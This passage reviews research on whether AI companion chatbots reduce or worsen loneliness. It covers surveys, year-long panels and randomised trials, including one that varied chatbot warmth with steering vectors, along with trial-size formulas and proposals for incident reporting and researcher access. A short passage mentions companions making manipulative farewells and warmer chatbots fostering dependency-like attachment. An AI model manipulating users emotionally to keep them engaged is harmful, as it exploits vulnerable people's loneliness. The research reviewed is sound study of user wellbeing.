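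Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI most often for productivity, rather than for company. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after resuming AI use (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

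This is good evidence that conversations with nothing harmful in them can still harm users' social lives. But the effect is small, and the participants knew that they had given up AI, so some may have made an extra effort to see people. The experiment also tested general assistants rather than companions. Someone who uses a companion because they have nobody else to ask might gain less from stopping, and would lose a source of comfort.

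### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The easiest study to run is a survey comparing how lonely companion users and other people are. Even if everyone responds honestly, it can give the wrong answer about whether companions make people lonelier, because lonely people are more likely to seek a companion.

Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely. Half of the lonely people start using a companion, and so do a tenth of the others, which makes 180 users. Suppose the companion ends the loneliness of 20 users and harms nobody. Afterwards, 80 of the 180 users (44%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). In a survey, users would be more than three times as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though the companion had reduced loneliness.

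*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, has this weakness but much richer data than most studies. Of those users, 244 donated 4,363 chat sessions containing 413,509 messages (Iyer, *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'*, 2025). Fewer than 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the app. But about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). A study that identifies companion users only by asking their main reason for using the app will therefore miss most of them.

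*People With AI Friends Feel Worse* found that users whose main reason for using a chatbot was companionship had lower wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.47 (−1 is the strongest possible negative correlation). Intense use was associated with low wellbeing mainly among people with few friends and relatives to confide in. Users who told the chatbot more about themselves also felt worse, although disclosure between people is usually associated with feeling better.

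These are strong associations, but the survey measured everyone only once. A woman whose marriage is ending may have low wellbeing, a lot to disclose and a new AI companion, all for the same reason. Researchers can adjust only for causes they measured, such as the size of her social network.

### Following the same people for a year

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered every time, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, 26 to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

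People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that, so loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. However, Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said that the broader measure captures a more stable trait, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers advise caution.

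*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Heavy users had lower wellbeing. Spending less time with other people would explain only about a quarter of this link, based on the study's estimates, although the researchers argue that it is the main reason. Users whose interaction with chatbots was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02. The rest of the association was about 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

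The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same point, and the first did not measure time with people. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to chatbots afterwards. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment cannot show what happened to the 743 people who did not answer.

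### What randomised trials have found

In a randomised trial, researchers assign companions at random, so lonely people should be spread evenly between the groups with and without one. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an effect of the companion.

Short experiments have the most favourable results. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas, AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the companion worked better than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based AI assistant. Feeling heard explained much of the reduction in loneliness, which also appeared in a week-long study.

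The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison was not quite equal because the paired students had briefly met in person. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

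*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chatbot use with three weeks of word games. It found no overall effect on participants' loneliness or relationships.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was and whether they discussed personal subjects. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

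In Fang and colleagues' randomised trial, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial did not randomise how much people chatted, so this finding does not prove that heavy use is harmful. As in a survey, people who were having a bad month may have chatted more.

### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

The most informative trial is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% finished.

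The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector made the chatbot act more as if it wanted a relationship, with jokes, displays of emotion and stories about itself. Subtracting it made the chatbot cool and formal. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations.

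In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a warmer chatbot grew more attached even as they enjoyed it less. They were 6 points sadder on average when the conversations ended each week than those with a cooler one, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

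Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people. If one person in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations, the average would change by only 0.003.

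People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people talk to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, the emotional group had about the same emotional health and the political group had better emotional health. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so this comparison is weaker, but it suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help more than they directly harmed.

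The researchers also looked for participants who came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. About 23% fitted this pattern. That figure means little alone, because random fluctuations could put a quarter of people in each of the four combinations of rising and falling scores. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. Roughly 25% of people given a warmer chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those given a cooler one, or one more person for every 23. When people also discussed their emotions, the estimate was one more for every 11. Participants received no clinical diagnosis, and nobody knows whether the pattern would last or lead to harm.

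Access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, which is some evidence that memory by itself does not make users dependent, at least over a month of short chats.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons are set side by side, because the trials asked different questions.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Question it can answer |
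|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI and one day without it | Are ChatGPT users less lonely if they take a break? |
| UBC | A chatbot, a fellow student and a journal | Which helps new students most? |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | A chatbot and word games | Does a companion do more than another daily pastime? |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and cooler chatbots | Does a warmer manner help or harm? |

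A companion can be better for users than YouTube but worse than a new friend. The British trial does not show that companions are harmless, because everyone in it used a chatbot.

Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure and when. Warmer chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. Researchers who measure loneliness straight after a chat will tend to find a benefit, but they may find none if they measure it weeks later.

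"Dose" can mean either how long people chat or how intensely the companion seeks a relationship. The British participants chatted for less than an hour a week, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for three hours a night. As for intensity, attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Making such a model somewhat warmer could therefore increase attachment, but making it much warmer might reduce it.

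A chatbot's effect can depend on what people use it for. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation were more likely to have it in real life. The wellbeing app Flourish encourages users to act on their plans and connect with other people, and it made no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the app among US college students. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that six weeks with a wellness companion improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not receive it.

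In a review of 58 sources, Li and colleagues found the strongest evidence of benefit for short-term symptom relief from therapy chatbots such as Therabot, while the evidence that companions reduce loneliness over the long term was still emerging. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a break-up. A month later, their distress had fallen by 2.6 points more than the control group's, a standardised difference of 0.26. A single conversation with a clear purpose can evidently help, but this result does not show how ongoing use affects people.

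The same use of AI may also affect people differently. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, although among users, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The difference between users and non-users was larger among people with fewer human connections, which is roughly the opposite of the Character.AI finding. Culture and age might explain the discrepancy, or the less connected Character.AI users might have had other problems. Neither study was randomised.

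Two effects can oppose each other in the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots were later slightly less lonely. But they were also more socially anxious, which predicted more loneliness. An average combining the two effects could be close to zero even if both were real.

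### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a difference between the averages of two equal groups, each group needs about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a difference of 0.1, the answer is 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

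For a harm that people either suffer or do not, the formula uses its rate in each group, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If a companion doubles the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000, this gives 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per group. The last two columns of the table show larger groups to allow for dropout, based on the 89% of participants who finished the British trial and the 37% who returned to the year-long Character.AI study.

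| Effect to detect | People per group | To recruit if 89% finish | To recruit if 37% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 440 | 1,060 |
| Difference of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 1,760 | 4,230 |
| Harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 26,400 | 63,400 |
| Harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 265,000 | 635,000 |

By this formula, the UBC trial, with about 99 students in each group, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the chatbot. Researchers need fewer people if they take each person's starting score into account. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half.

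A long trial also needs more people because some will stop using the companion they were given, and some in the comparison group will download one. If this halves the difference in use between the groups, it roughly halves the measured effect, and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it.

Recruiting more people does not correct the bias that dropout can cause. In the trial of 23,500 people per group, researchers would expect about 24 cases of harm in one group and 47 in the other. If 23 of the people the companion harmed stopped answering, both groups would report about the same number of cases.

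Trials can determine whether a companion changes average loneliness, mood or time with friends over several months, and whether a particular feature improves or worsens these outcomes. A year-long trial is feasible, although the main randomised trials so far have lasted six weeks or less. But no ordinary trial is likely to determine whether companions increase suicide attempts or psychosis, or how they affect someone who starts using one at 13 and continues for a decade. Answering those questions requires surveillance, which means continuously collecting data on harms among all users.

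### Experiments on live products

Companies can run much larger trials than universities. Meta already gives users different versions of its AI characters for a week at a time to see which increases engagement. A company could use the same method to randomise a feature, such as how the companion responds to a goodbye, and then ask users about loneliness three months later. A company with a million users could easily reach 23,500 per group.

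The main objection is about consent, since few users who accept an app's terms of service expect the company to vary how affectionate their companion is to see how it affects them. A company should ask users to opt in, have an ethics board approve the trial, and never assign anyone to a version that it has good reason to think is dangerous. Participants who opt in are less typical of the app's users, but the comparison between them remains fair.

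Removing a companion or one of its features can also harm users. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported heartbreak, depression and a general decline in wellbeing, according to Iyer. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) notes that the consequences of such disruptions may depend on how the change is made. A long version of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues would require devoted users to give up a companion for a year, which would therefore be harder to justify than testing a new feature on people who have never had it.

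In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small random group, checks for problems, and then extends it to more people. If 10,000 people out of a million receive it first, a harm that normally affects 1 in 1,000 would produce about 10 cases, or about 20 if the new model doubled the rate. The company could notice this difference if it could count the cases, but many of them happen outside the app. Staged release also works poorly for slow harms, because the company may replace the model before they appear. It also raises a question of fairness, because the first group is exposed to any new harms while everyone else has to wait for any improvements.

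### Surveillance, linked records and outside researchers

Incident reporting is the quickest way to notice a rare harm. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to submit brief reports of episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, much as they report suspected drug side effects. A cluster of similar reports could alert a company within weeks.

Reports alone cannot show how common a harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. If 30 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, a service with a million users would have 300 new cases annually even if it never harmed anyone. Publicity could also lead clinicians to report more of these cases. A report may reveal a patient's diagnosis and private conversations, so it should contain no more than investigators need, and the patient should decide whether to include the transcript.

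Morrin and colleagues propose that people donate transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, so that studies can estimate rates rather than just collect reports. The records would show hospital admissions, medication changes, self-harm and involuntary treatment. Linkage also makes dropout less of a problem, because people who stop answering surveys still appear in the records. It works best if people enrol before anything has gone wrong, because a collection of transcripts only from people who later became ill would have no comparison group.

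Combining chats with health records creates a greater privacy risk than using either source alone. A chat can identify someone through their job, town and family even after software removes their name, and it can reveal private information about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part. Someone who is acutely psychotic or manic may also be unable to give meaningful consent. Morrin and colleagues recommend using as little data as possible, storing identities separately and allowing analysis only in secure research environments. Researchers could also ask participants to confirm their consent after they recover. The combined data would still be incomplete, because only about a fifth of the users in *The Rise of AI Companions* donated chats, and health records omit people who never seek care.

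Outside researchers also need information that only the companies have. *Living with AI Companions* could not determine whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during the study, so it could not separate the effects of a year of companionship from those of a new model. Li and colleagues recommend that companies publish a record of safety-relevant updates for each version, which would solve part of this problem without exposing any conversations.

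Studying users' outcomes requires more access, and a company that chooses the researchers can favour those who ask convenient questions. Four of the 11 researchers on the OpenAI and MIT trial worked for OpenAI. Their null results and warning about heavy use hardly make the company look good, but outsiders could not have run the same trial without its help. An independent body, rather than the company, could decide which proposals to approve.

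Companies object that giving researchers access to their data could reveal trade secrets, and users may reasonably object that more strangers would read their chats. Both risks are smaller if researchers send their analysis code to the company's secure system and receive only summary statistics, such as the rate of hospital admissions among users of each version. The independent body would still need to check that the company had run the code on complete data.
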